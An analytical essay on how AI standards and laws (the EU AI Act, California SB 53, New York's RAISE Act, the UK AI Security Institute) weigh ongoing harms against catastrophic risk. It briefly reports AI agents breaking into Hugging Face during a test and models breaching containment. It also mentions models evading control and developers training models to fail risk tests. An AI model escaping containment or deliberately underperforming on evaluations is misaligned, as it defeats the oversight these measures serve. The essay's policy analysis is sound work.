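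A participant can rate their concern about both harms 9 out of 10, but an agency with twenty inspectors has to choose how many to send to the bank and how many to the frontier laboratory. The experiments don't show how warnings of extinction affect research funding, parliamentary time or regulators' budgets. To find out, researchers could compare what public bodies spent on each kind of harm before and after they adopted an existential-risk agenda. The experiments also took place in 2024, before the AI incidents of 2026, and they don't show how years of alarming coverage might affect people's concern.

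Campaigners have a different reason to talk about present harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that warnings of extinction have not mobilised the public for long. They tested messages on 1,063 people and report that concern rises when messages discuss lost jobs, damaged relationships or mental health. A standard that records such harms might win more public support, but that support would be weak evidence of which dangers are greatest.

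### Rejecting the choice

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, call it a mistake to see short-term and long-term issues as disconnected. Present policies and research can shape what happens much later, so people who worry about the distant future have reason to care about them. For example, a law that lets outsiders inspect lending software might give inspectors experience they later need for more dangerous systems. People who work on present harms could also use the forecasts and contingency plans of those who work on long-term risks.

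Prunkl and Whittlestone find four separate questions behind the labels "near-term" and "long-term":

- **Capabilities:** does the problem come from current AI or from much more advanced systems?
- **Impacts:** will the effects come soon or last far into the future?
- **Certainty:** how well do we understand the problem?
- **Extremity:** how large could the harm be?

One answer doesn't always predict the others. A current capability may have a very long-term impact, as when a simple loan program could keep one group poor for generations. Neither of the two standards derived above would record this well, because one covers only advanced models and the other counts harms as they occur. A standard that recorded all four answers would do better, though someone would still have to judge how long the effects might last.

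Confusing the questions can also lead people to argue past each other. The AI researcher Oren Etzioni answered Bostrom with a survey in which experts didn't expect superhuman AI soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell pointed out that Bostrom's argument doesn't depend on that. Prunkl and Whittlestone think the real disagreement was about how important and feasible it was to work on the problem already.

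Kasirzadeh goes further and argues that ongoing harms could themselves lead to an existential catastrophe. Most discussion concerns "decisive" risks, in which a superintelligent system suddenly causes disaster. She adds "accumulative" risks, in which smaller disruptions weaken society until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse.

She illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. Years of deepfakes, surveillance, insecure household devices and job losses have left people distrustful and economies fragile. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts power on three continents. Markets crash and riots break out. Governments are too busy with their own crises to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

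Connections between systems can make them much more likely to fail together. Suppose power, banking, hospitals, telephones and food supplies each have a 10% chance of failing in a given year. If the failures are independent, the chance that all five fail is 0.1<sup>5</sup>, or 1 in 100,000. If a power failure raises the chance of each of the others to 50%, that chance becomes 0.1 × 0.5<sup>4</sup>, or 1 in 160. An assessor who rates one system at a time would miss this difference, whichever harm she puts first.

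In the invented ranking, the companion app's existential score might rise from 1 to 4 if the app makes millions of people easier to manipulate. Its total would then be 8 − 4*w*, and the order would flip at *w* = 2/3, so some people who put existential risk first would investigate the app before the frontier model.

One objection is that many civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity or its prospects. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is much more closely connected, citing the spread and economic effects of COVID-19. The pandemic shows how fast a disruption can travel, but societies recovered, so it is weak evidence for permanent collapse. She also says there is no inherent reason to think the accumulative route less plausible than the decisive one. This may be true, but we still wouldn't know how likely either is, and she accepts that measuring accumulative risk will need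 new methods.

Kasirzadeh's argument is more persuasive as a warning about separate standards. If one group of experts uses the language of social harm and another uses the language of catastrophe, risks can build up between them without either group noticing, which she calls "the risk fragmentation problem". She proposes central oversight of advanced AI alongside a network of bodies that monitor particular sectors and share data. The two parts of this proposal correspond quite closely to the two derived standards, but sharing data requires at least some common categories.

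People who weigh the harms differently may still agree on such rules. *Bridging the gap* proposes that the two camps adopt what lawyers call an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people support the same policy for different reasons. One person might want companies to report serious incidents because the victims deserve compensation, and another because incidents can give early warning of a loss of control. The agreement would be harder to maintain when an inspector had time for only one system, because the choice of system would depend on whose reasons took priority.

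### Facts, values and who sets the weight

Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard argue in *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* that realists and pluralists about intelligence, who tend to fear different harms, also favour different ways of testing and regulating AI. Realists, who see intelligence as one general capacity, tend to combine tests into an overall score and support rules based on general capability. Pluralists, who see it as many abilities, prefer separate tests for each area and rules for each application. This is roughly the difference between the two standards derived above.

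The two groups can also draw opposite conclusions from the same results. If models improve steadily as they grow, a realist may see progress towards general intelligence, while a pluralist sees better performance on particular benchmarks. If a model fails at planning, the realist expects more data or a larger model to fix it, while the pluralist suspects a basic difference from human thought. More evidence might therefore do less to settle the argument than one would hope.

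Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard draw this pattern from published arguments, not a survey, so we don't know how many researchers fit it. Exceptions are possible. A pluralist could fear a specialised system that designs pathogens, such as the "Pandemic AI" that Hendrycks and colleagues describe, even if it could do almost nothing else. A realist who expects superintelligence in fifty years could think that discrimination matters more today.

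Prunkl and Whittlestone list other factual disagreements, about how fast AI will advance, how severe each harm would be, and whether anyone can influence the distant future. These could explain much of the argument over priorities. But the fourth premise requires only that values explain part of it, and forecasts can't settle what we owe to future people or to the worst off.

Experts can estimate the scores, but they have no special authority over the weight. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want the people AI affects to have a say in defining AGI. They suggest elected representatives or citizens' assemblies, in which a selected group of ordinary people debates an issue, rather than a referendum on every technical question. An assembly could hear from the bank's rejected applicants and users of the companion app before choosing a weight. Somebody would have to speak for people who haven't been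 born yet.

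## Which harms laws and public institutes have chosen to measure

Legislators and government institutes already choose between harms, though no citizens' assembly has yet chosen a weight for existential risk. They make these choices when they decide what developers must test for and how bad a result has to be before anyone acts. They publish most of their choices, some with numbers, so we can check which harms they count.

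### How the EU identifies systemic risk

The European Union's AI Act doesn't use the term AGI, but it is probably the closest thing in law to a shared standard for general AI. Its basic category is the general-purpose AI model, which Article 3 defines as one that displays significant generality, can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many other products. Stricter rules apply to general-purpose models "with systemic risk". Their developers must also test them for dangers, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

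There are two ways into the stricter class under *Article 51*, in the European Commission's published text:

1. The model has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models.
2. The Commission designates the model because its capabilities or its impact are equivalent to that.

The Act presumes high-impact capabilities if training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations, the elementary sums a computer does. A common rule of thumb estimates this figure by multiplying six by the number of parameters (the model's learned numbers) and by the number of pieces of text in training. For a model with 100 billion parameters and 20 trillion pieces of text:

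6 × 10<sup>11</sup> × (2 × 10<sup>13</sup>) = 1.2 × 10<sup>25</sup>

This model is just inside the class. With 15 trillion pieces of text, the total would be 9 × 10<sup>24</sup>, and the presumption wouldn't apply. A developer can contest the presumption but has to argue from the model's capabilities, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). Having few users apparently wouldn't be enough.

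When the Commission designates a model, it uses a longer list of criteria in Annex XIII of the Act, including the training data, the kinds of input and output, autonomy, access to tools, and the number of registered users. Another criterion is whether the model's reach gives it a high impact on the EU market, which the Act presumes once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it.

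### Closeness to the frontier as a proxy for risk

The first way into the class depends on how close a model is to the frontier, which is a measure of progress. *Recital 111*, in the Act's explanatory preamble, states that systemic risks result from particularly high capabilities and that training compute is one way to approximate those capabilities. The test therefore uses compute to estimate capability and, through it, risk.

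Training compute is quite a sensible first screen because a developer can estimate it before training starts, when there is no model to test. Ren and colleagues also found that compute was a very good guide to how much older models knew about biological weapons.

The definition of high-impact capabilities is more of a problem, because it is relative to the most advanced models. Suppose those models score 80 on some capability index in 2026, and a score of 70 is enough to help a beginner make a weapon. A model that scores 72 is dangerous but doesn't match the most advanced ones. If the most advanced models score 95 by 2028, the ones that scored 80 no longer match them either, but they are just as dangerous as before unless defences have improved.

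The compute threshold is a fixed number, so it avoids this problem until somebody updates it. The European Commission says it may update the threshold so that it "continues to single out the most advanced models". That is a good reason to raise a threshold that measures progress, but a risk assessor might want to lower it. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better algorithms multiply effective compute by about three each year. After two years, a developer could match a model trained with 10<sup>25</sup> operations using a ninth of the compute, or about 1.1 × 10<sup>24</sup>. A regulator who wanted to keep catching equally dangerous models would therefore have to lower the threshold as the frontier advanced.

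The choice is becoming urgent. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that tens of models would probably pass the 10<sup>25</sup> compute threshold within months and that the Commission had not committed to updating it. *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) reported that an internal Commission note from February listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities and the systemic-risk criteria among the items to set aside. If that is still the plan, the Commission will adjust the compute threshold, which is a proxy for risk, before it refines the criteria most closely tied to risk.

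The class misses some dangers wherever the threshold is set. A specialised model that designs viruses may lack "significant generality" and so not count as a general-purpose model. The "Pandemic AI" that Hendrycks and colleagues describe could be such a model. Article 3 also excludes models that a developer uses only for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. Huijts argues in *Pacing Frontier AI Models* that incidents during controlled tests may therefore escape the Act. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test.

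The European Commission's AI Office has asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information that a capability score would not provide. It wanted them to describe every case in which a model breached containment and what they had changed in their risk assessments as a result, according to the Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, from November 2026.

### Counting users

The Commission's research service, the JRC (2025), published separate studies by outside experts on compute, capabilities, safety benchmarks and reach. The study on reach, *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025), deals mainly with bias. If a chatbot slightly favours one side on political questions, a single conversation hardly matters, but millions of them might shift public debate, even if the model is far from the frontier.

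Röttger and colleagues think reach alone could not plausibly cause a catastrophe, so its risks are probably less severe than those of frontier capabilities. But they think these milder risks are almost certainly causing harm already, whereas people disagree about how likely the catastrophic ones are. A regulator who must choose between them faces a smaller version of the choice between ongoing harms and existential risk.

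Röttger and colleagues propose to measure reach by counting the people who send a model more than a set number of requests a month. Companies that offer access to the model would report their counts, and the regulator would add them up. If a company used one account with a model's developer to run an app for two million people, the developer would report only one user, so the app company would have to report too. The total would be 2,000,001, because the app company is counted along with its users, but the difference is trivial. They expect that companies would have to start reporting at some thousands of users, and that reach would count towards systemic risk only in the millions.

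Their definition excludes people who encounter a model's output without using the model, since otherwise almost everyone online would count. This is reasonable for measuring influence on users, but it could badly understate the effect of decisions made with the model's help. If fifty loan officers use a model to judge a million applications, its reach under this definition is the fifty officers and none of the applicants.

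Adding reach would also have drawbacks. It would bring in more companies and require regulators to have expertise in bias as well as weapons, and it might make the law more contentious where people see bias as a political question. Röttger and colleagues leave that decision to policymakers.

The Act isn't clear on whether reach alone is enough to class a model as a systemic risk. Recital 111 treats a large impact through reach as an alternative to high-impact capabilities. But Article 3 defines systemic risk as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, which seems to rule out a widely used chatbot without such capabilities.

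### Rules for particular uses

The Act deals with lending programs separately. It lists "high-risk" uses, including credit scoring, hiring, education, policing and migration, and regulates systems for those uses regardless of how much compute went into them. *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, a scholarly note on the law, describes two main motives for the Act. One was to prevent harm to health, safety and fundamental rights, especially non-discrimination and privacy, and the other was to stop member states from adopting conflicting rules.

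When a program is used for lending, the regulator has something definite to measure. The AI Act requires the bank's supplier to check the training data for bias, report how accurate the program is, and design it so that staff can oversee it. One person's death can count as a serious incident, and so can a breach of the laws that protect fundamental rights. The Act doesn't cover software that only follows rules people wrote by hand. If a bank turned down the same applicants using a simple checklist, the Act would not apply, though discrimination law still would.

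The EU already has separate rules for advanced models and for sensitive uses, and it has put them into practice at different speeds. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the Commission gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information that month. Most of the duties for the listed high-risk uses begin only on 2 December 2027, after a postponement described in National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*. The Commission's main reason for the delay was that the technical standards weren't ready, so I don't read the delay as a judgement that discrimination matters less. But people whom a lending program treats unfairly have to wait longer for this protection.

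### The dispute over the Code of Practice

Developers of models with systemic risk can show that they comply with the Act by following the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a voluntary document written by independent experts. Its drafters changed their minds about whether discrimination should be among the systemic risks that every developer must assess.

The first draft, in November 2024, had large-scale discrimination on its main list of risks, next to cyberattacks and weapons. The third draft, in March 2025, moved it to a second list of risks that developers might consider. The main list now had four risks, and the drafters said they had "sharpened" it to focus on risks specific to high-impact capabilities.

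Civil society groups objected strongly. *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), by the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital rights group, attributes the draft's flaws to a narrow reading of the Act that requires a causal link between high-impact capabilities and systemic risk. The Act's own examples of systemic risk, in *Recital 110*, include harmful bias, discrimination and threats to privacy. In a joint letter, CDT (2025) and other groups added that the draft would be a poor model for later standards because it mentioned fundamental rights for information only and didn't tell developers where to start investigating.

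Even weak models can discriminate, so it is hard to call discrimination specific to high-impact capabilities, and the definition in Article 3 carries more legal weight than a recital. But the drafters don't seem to have applied the specificity test evenly, because they kept manipulation on the main list even though weak models can help to manipulate people too.

The final Code, from July 2025, is a compromise. Developers must always assess four risks, which CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists:

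- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats
- loss of control
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation

Before a major decision, such as a release or a large training run, they must also list other possible systemic risks, based on types that include risks to fundamental rights and the well-being of society, as ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) explains. A developer therefore has to consider discrimination, but it decides for itself whether the risk is systemic. If it decides the risk isn't systemic, the Code doesn't require it to run any further tests.

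The Code requires more evidence for the risks that a developer does assess. Signatories accept that they will often need at least state-of-the-art methods, unless a simpler one can conclusively rule out the risk. This sets the burden of proof where Rudner would set it when errors are serious, but only for risks on the list.

Developers' public objections were mostly about matters other than the Code's list of harms. Meta refused to sign, complaining that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and criticised the rest, especially the rules on copyright. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. Much of the final list must have been familiar to them, since their own frameworks already covered weapons, and OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's also covered cyberattacks. Manipulation was less familiar, and Google DeepMind added it to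 its framework only that September.

### California and New York put a number on catastrophe

The EU has a numerical threshold for compute but none for how much harm makes a risk systemic. California did both in SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026. A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things in that incident:

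- give expert-level help with creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or act in a way that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- evade the control of its developer or user.

A frontier model is one trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, ten times the EU threshold. The heaviest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

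Some imaginary cases, each involving a frontier model, make it easier to see what this definition covers.

| Foreseeable harm | Catastrophic risk under SB 53? |
| --- | --- |
| The model helps a group release a nerve agent, killing 60 people | yes |
| The same attack kills 40 and injures nobody else | no, too few people |
| A companion app contributes to 200 separate suicides over a year | no, there is no single incident |
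| The model miscalculates a drug dose for a whole hospital, killing 60 people | probably not, since it does none of the three things |
| A bank's program wrongly rejects 20,000 loan applicants | no |

The fourth case shows that whether a harm counts under California's law depends on its cause as well as its size. The causes California chose closely match the developers' own lists of dangers. The law also covers harms short of existential risk, since fifty deaths would be a terrible accident but would not threaten humanity.

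SB 53 also includes a simple version of uplift, since it doesn't count information that people could get in much the same form from public sources other than AI models. The comparison leaves out other AI models, so a company can't excuse a dangerous answer by saying a rival's model would have given it too.

California law defines the harm but lets developers decide how to measure capabilities. Each large developer publishes a framework with its own thresholds for when a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk. The EU has a definite rule about compute but only a vague one about harm. California also requires developers to send summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments for internally used models to the state, so its law covers some of the laboratory work that the EU's class of models leaves out.

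The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Amendments in 2026 largely adopted California's wording, including the figure of more than 50 people. New York halved its casualty figure to match California, not because of new evidence about the danger. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in most cases in California.

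Both states leave ongoing harms mainly to other laws. California's SB 243, for instance, requires companion chatbot companies to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts and, from July 2027, to report each year how often they referred someone to a crisis service. That figure measures ongoing harm, or at least warning signs of it, regardless of how capable the chatbot is.

### From Safety to Security

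Public institutes can change their priorities in a press release because they don't need to put them into legal definitions. In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It said the institute would focus on serious risks with security implications, such as weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said at the same time that the institute's work wouldn't change.

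The institute's publications suggest that he was largely right, and that the new name mostly described what the institute was already doing. Its early plans did include societal harms, and in February 2024 it described a test of whether a model's career advice varied with the user's background. But when it published results for five models that May, they covered chemistry and biology, cyberattacks, autonomous tasks, and how easily users could get around safeguards. None of these was a test of bias.

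The institute also kept studying AI's effects on society. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, covers political persuasion and emotional dependence, as well as the same security topics and tests of whether models could copy themselves. In a survey for the report, 33% of British participants had used AI for emotional support or companionship in the past year, and 4% did so daily. The institute does not seem to have published a major test of discrimination since its name changed, so the sentence about bias may have had some effect. It is hard to tell how much the institute would have done otherwise.

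The change gave some ongoing harms more priority and others less, so it wasn't simply a choice between existential risk and ongoing harms. The government gave the institute a new team to work with the Home Office on criminal misuse, including fraud and child sexual abuse, which are already happening. It gave lower priority to unfairness by the systems themselves. Equality and data protection laws still cover bias in lending or hiring, but the regulators who enforce them don't have the institute's access to unreleased models.

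The United States made a similar change in June 2025, when its AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. That September, the center compared models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with American ones. One of its tests counted how often the models repeated misleading Chinese government narratives, and DeepSeek's did so about four times as often as the American models. An institute in Beijing would be very unlikely to have chosen that test, and might well have tested for American bias instead.

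### What each standard leaves to others

| Standard | What it counts | Size of harm | What it mostly leaves to other rules |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU systemic-risk class and Code | closeness to the frontier, four compulsory risks, and others the developer identifies | no figure, but effects must be able to spread at scale | unfair decisions in particular uses |
| EU high-risk uses | accuracy, bias, oversight and incidents in sensitive settings | can be one person | dangers from general models |
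| California's SB 53, and New York's RAISE Act from 2027 | weapons, autonomous crime or cyberattacks, and loss of control | more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion, in one incident | discrimination, privacy and harm to individual users |
| UK AI Security Institute | security risks, criminal misuse, loss of control and some effects on society | no figure | bias and freedom of speech |

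The EU's two standards together cover far more than either does alone, so it would be unfair to judge any legislature by only one of its standards. California's legislature, for example, is concerned about suicidal chatbot users even though SB 53 does not cover them.

The imaginary companion app with millions of users shows how these standards can still leave a harm uncovered. The EU's AI Act doesn't list companionship as a high-risk use. Unless the app manipulates or exploits people in ways the Act prohibits, its main specific duty is to tell them that they are talking to an AI. If the app runs on a model with systemic risk, the model's developer has to assess harmful manipulation, but the Code doesn't cover products that other companies build with the model. If the app runs on a smaller model, perhaps no one has to make that assessment. Of the measures in these standards, a count of users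 would be the most likely to bring the app to a regulator's attention, and the Commission can already consider such counts when it designates a model as having systemic risk.

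## The case for one shared standard, and the alternatives

The EU and California regulate advanced AI without defining AGI, but governments still receive a lot of advice about it. One recommendation in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *U.S. China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024) is that Congress fund a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from a Washington think tank, and RAND's *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI* also advise governments on the subject. Each uses a different definition:

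- **The commission:** at least as good as people in all cognitive domains, and better than the sharpest human minds at every task.
- **CNAS:** human levels of performance on a wide variety of tasks.
- **RAND:** as good as or better than people at most economically useful cognitive work.

The commission and CNAS each present their own definition as what AGI "generally" means. A system that did most office work as well as the average employee would meet RAND's definition and probably CNAS's, but not the commission's. RAND finds it plausible that AGI will emerge between 2030 and 2040, or even earlier. A politician who combined RAND's dates with the commission's definition would expect far more than RAND had forecast.

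### Comparable claims and flattering definitions

The simplest argument for one standard is that it would prevent such mix-ups. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date for an even chance of "high-level machine intelligence" was 2047, while the date for full automation of labour was 2116. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, RAND's April 2026 review, cites this 69-year gap as an example of how much forecasts depend on the definition. Full automation requires machines that can do the work and employers who adopt them. Framing the question differently while keeping the same definition shifts the date by only ten to 15 years. A shared standard would let people tell whether two forecasts were about the same thing, though it wouldn't make the forecasts accurate.

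A shared standard would also leave less room to pick a flattering definition. OpenAI's charter defines AGI by economically valuable work, but Blili-Hamelin and colleagues (2025) cite press reports that OpenAI and Microsoft had privately agreed to define it by whether OpenAI's systems could generate at least $100 billion in profits. A system that did most people's jobs but cost too much to run would meet the charter's definition but not the private one.

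J. E. Aguilera Briones gives a subtler example in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*. In recent years, people have commonly argued that AI is already AGI because it outperforms a well-educated adult at many tasks. The AGI Score uses the same comparison but requires AI to match the adult across ten domains, which neither GPT-4 nor GPT-5 did. Someone who makes the common argument can therefore sound as if they are claiming that AI meets the AGI Score's stricter requirement, when they have only shown that it does well at many tasks.

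These are good reasons to want a standard that specifies the tasks and the comparison group, but they don't show that it should also measure risk. If companies had to meet the standard before announcing AGI, they would have a strong reason to influence whoever wrote it.

### Advice in a simulated crisis

Another argument is that the definition affects what people do. RAND's review reports that in 2024 exercises, participants' policy recommendations "varied dramatically" with how they defined AGI and how much lead time they thought they had.

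Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) ran a scenario six times and summarise the results in *Infinite Potential*. Participants advised the US president on how to respond to two developments. They first learned that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company claimed to have crossed a performance threshold that represented AGI, and asked for government support. They report that participants' definitions of AGI affected their recommendations indirectly, by shaping how much time they thought the government had.

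A shared definition would have removed one source of disagreement, but others would have remained. Participants who worried more about China than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American AI or counter China's progress. Those who put safety first were willing to give up some of America's advantage for an understanding with China. Nobody seems to have assigned the definitions in the exercises at random, so participants' general outlook could have shaped both the definition they used and the advice they gave.

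Participants also had to judge whether the technical claims were true. A standard with agreed tests would have helped them do this more than a shared definition alone, because a company can claim to meet any definition that nobody can check.

### What the driving levels classify

Morris and colleagues modelled Levels of AGI on the levels of driving automation. SAE International, an association of engineers, first published those levels in 2014 and has revised them several times.

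| Level | What the car does | What the person does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | gives warnings or brief emergency help | drives |
| 1 | steers or controls its speed | does the rest of the driving |
| 2 | steers and controls its speed | watches the road and steps in when necessary |
| 3 | does all the driving in certain conditions | takes over when the car asks |
| 4 | does all the driving in certain conditions, and stops safely if something goes wrong | need not take over |
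| 5 | does all the driving wherever a person could | need not take over |

SAE's levels of driving automation describe how the person and the car divide the work, not how well the car drives. A Level 4 shuttle might only circle a car park at walking pace, while a Level 2 car steers itself along a motorway with a driver watching. SAE says the levels are descriptive and technical, with no legal force of their own, and that a higher level isn't necessarily better, more sophisticated or later to reach the market. Manufacturers assign the level based on what they designed the feature to do, not on a driving test.

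This weakens the precedent considerably. The driving levels don't directly measure progress or risk, so their success can't show that one scale can measure both. Their closest equivalent in Levels of AGI is the separate autonomy scale, which also describes how work is divided between person and machine.

Regulators use the levels to decide which rules apply. The US road safety agency adopted them in 2016, and in 2021 it ordered companies to report certain crashes, with different criteria for Level 2 and for Levels 3 to 5. The crash reports provide evidence about danger that the levels lack. California's permit rules for testing autonomous cars covered Levels 3 to 5 but not Level 2. Tesla told the state's officials that the software it sold as "Full Self-Driving" was Level 2. The classification was reasonable because a driver had to supervise, but it gave officials a very different impression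 from the one the name gave customers.

Debbie Hopkins and Tim Schwanen argue that SAE's levels promote a single vision of transport, and they are partly right. Numbers from 0 to 5 look like a ranking, whatever SAE says, and a city doesn't move up it by replacing car journeys with buses and cycle lanes. But regulators needed some way to tell cars that require a driver from cars that don't, and enthusiasm for driverless cars is much older than the levels.

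### How a common measure changes what it measures

The sociologists Espeland and Stevens, whom the critics of Levels of AGI cite, use "commensuration" to mean turning different qualities into amounts on one scale. The process discards information, and somebody has to decide what to discard. Aguilera Briones draws on their work to argue that whoever designs a scale has power in two ways, by building values into it and then by hiding those values behind a number.

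Espeland later studied American law schools with Michael Sauder and found that a magazine's rankings had changed the schools they were supposed to describe. Applicants' test scores counted towards a school's rank, so schools moved scholarship money from students who needed it to applicants with high scores.

AI developers would probably respond to an AGI standard in a similar way. If a better synthetic voice earned as many points as better mathematics and cost less to build, a company that wanted a high score would start with the voice. This may be tolerable in a measure of progress, because the voice has improved. But a developer can lower a risk score by training the model to fail the test, without making the model any less dangerous.

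The feature of the driving levels that carries over best is that their categories are easy to check. It is fairly clear whether a person has to watch the road, but not whether a system reaches the median of skilled adults at "most" cognitive tasks, at least until somebody chooses the tasks and says how many are enough. The driving levels also apply to a feature in stated conditions, not to the whole car. An AI standard could likewise rate a product together with its permissions and safeguards, which would distinguish Anthropic's Fable from Mythos even though their weights are identical.

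SAE notes that a higher level doesn't mean a better one, but people still read the levels that way. A note that an AGI level is not a danger rating probably wouldn't stop people from reading it as one either.

### Four alternatives

The alternatives to a single AGI level differ in how well they let people compare systems, how much they help with decisions, and how openly they state the values behind them. These are rough judgements:

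| Option | Comparability | Usefulness for decisions | Openness about values |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a single AGI level | good, once it has agreed tests | poor for risk | poor, unless its authors explain their choices |
| shared results, separate verdicts | good | good | good, if both rules are public |
| a profile with several triggers | good | depends on how the triggers combine | fairly good |
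| risk models | poor between different groups of experts | good for harms people can count | good, if the experts' estimates are public |
| no AGI standard | poor for claims about AGI | good for specific dangers | good, if people state specific goals |

### Shared results, separate verdicts

The most modest alternative is to share the test results but judge them by separate rules for progress and risk. Suppose a model breaks into a test network in 30 of 100 attempts. The 95% confidence interval for its success rate is about 22% to 40%. A progress rule might credit the model with the ability once the lower end of the interval passes 50%, and a risk rule might require safeguards once the upper end passes 20%. Under these rules, the model would need safeguards but would not yet be credited with the ability.

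Aguilera Briones supports this kind of division, although his own framework is for settling claims about AGI. He accepts that a definition meant to trigger early protection can reasonably tolerate false alarms that a public verdict on AGI should not. RAND's review goes further and distinguishes between when a capability first exists, when it is widely used, and when it affects society. Safety rules should respond when the capability first exists, because a model can be dangerous before anyone sells it. Labour and education policy can respond to economic changes as they appear. Shared results could therefore serve more than two kinds of decision.

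This option doesn't settle which tests to run, and no rule can take bias in loan decisions into account if nobody tests for it. The tests also need constant upkeep, since leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, according to RAND's review. The public may find it odd to hear that a model is "not yet" capable and also needs safeguards, but this seems a fairly small problem, since people cope with a car that does well in an emissions test and badly in a crash test.

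### A profile with several triggers

*From Checklists to Clusters* (Reynolds, 2025) modifies the AGI Score of Hendrycks and colleagues by giving the ten domains different weights and testing whether a model's abilities last.

Reynolds bases his weights mainly on research into which abilities are most closely tied to general intelligence in people. In his example, reasoning gets 14%, mathematics and general knowledge 13% each, and speed 6%. Applying these weights to GPT-5's published results raises its score from 57% to about 64%, which puts the same model above the 60% mark that Reynolds suggests for closer monitoring.

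One of Reynolds's example weights is hard to reconcile with his argument. He complains that equal weighting makes too little of a system's failure to store any new memories, yet his example lowers the weight of memory storage from 10% to 7%, so such a system would lose fewer points. He calls the weights illustrative and wants developers to report a range of scores, which at least makes the choice of weights visible.

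The tests of lasting ability deal with memory more directly. Reynolds measures three things on a scale from 0 to 1:

- **Profile stability** is whether the model keeps the same pattern of strengths and weaknesses when testers change the conditions.
- **Durable learning** is how much of what testers teach the model it still knows after one, three and seven days, in fresh sessions without outside tools.
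- **Error correction** is whether the model makes fewer mistakes over repeated attempts.

He multiplies the three results and takes the cube root, so that one weak result pulls the total down sharply. A model with 0.9, 0.2 and 0.9 has an ordinary average of 0.67, but its stability score is:

(0.9 × 0.2 × 0.9)<sup>1/3</sup> ≈ 0.55

Reynolds then suggests three tiers of oversight:

| Tier | Weighted score | Stability score | Further condition | Response |
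| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | above 60% | above 0.75 | none | assessments every three months |
| B | above 75% | above 0.85 | durable learning above 0.7 after three days | independent audits and outside attempts to make the model misbehave |
| C | above 90% | above 0.9 | all three stability measures above levels set from human results | restrictions on use and a full assessment |

A system has to meet every condition in a tier. This rule is sensible for deciding whether a system has general intelligence, because it stops a company from making up for a poor memory with a huge score in mathematics, but it is a bad way to decide whether the system is dangerous. A model with a weighted score of 95% that forgets almost everything between sessions would still need a durable-learning score of about 0.42 to reach Tier A, even with perfect results on the other two measures. It would miss the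 tier, and so trigger nothing, even if it were the best hacker in the world.

The rule would even let developers avoid oversight by leaving out long-term memory. Reynolds designed his conditions to stop companies from exaggerating what their models can do, but a company facing an audit has a motive to understate it.

The problem is easy to fix, because a risk trigger can require any one of several conditions, while a progress level requires all of them. For example, a model might need an audit if it had broad and stable abilities, passed a hacking threshold, or had ten million users. This would make the profile much more useful for assessing risk, though two of those triggers would need information that Reynolds's tests don't collect. His thresholds and predictions also have not yet been tested, and he wants regulators to set real cut-offs only after they have seen results from many models.

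### Turning scores into expected losses

Another approach is to convert test results into estimates of harm. SaferAI, a French non-profit, has worked on such estimates for cyberattacks. Its researchers break an attack into parts and ask experts how an AI model with a given benchmark score would change each part.

Here is an invented example. Criminals attack small businesses, and the expected loss in a year is:

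groups × attempts per group × chance of success × loss per success

A new model solves 60% of the tasks in a hacking benchmark. Two experts estimate what would happen if criminals could use it:

| | Without the model | Expert A | Expert B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Criminal groups | 100 | 100 | 150 |
| Attempts per group per year | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 2% | 3% | 6% |
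| Loss per success | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| **Expected loss per year** | **$10 million** | **$15 million** | **$45 million** |

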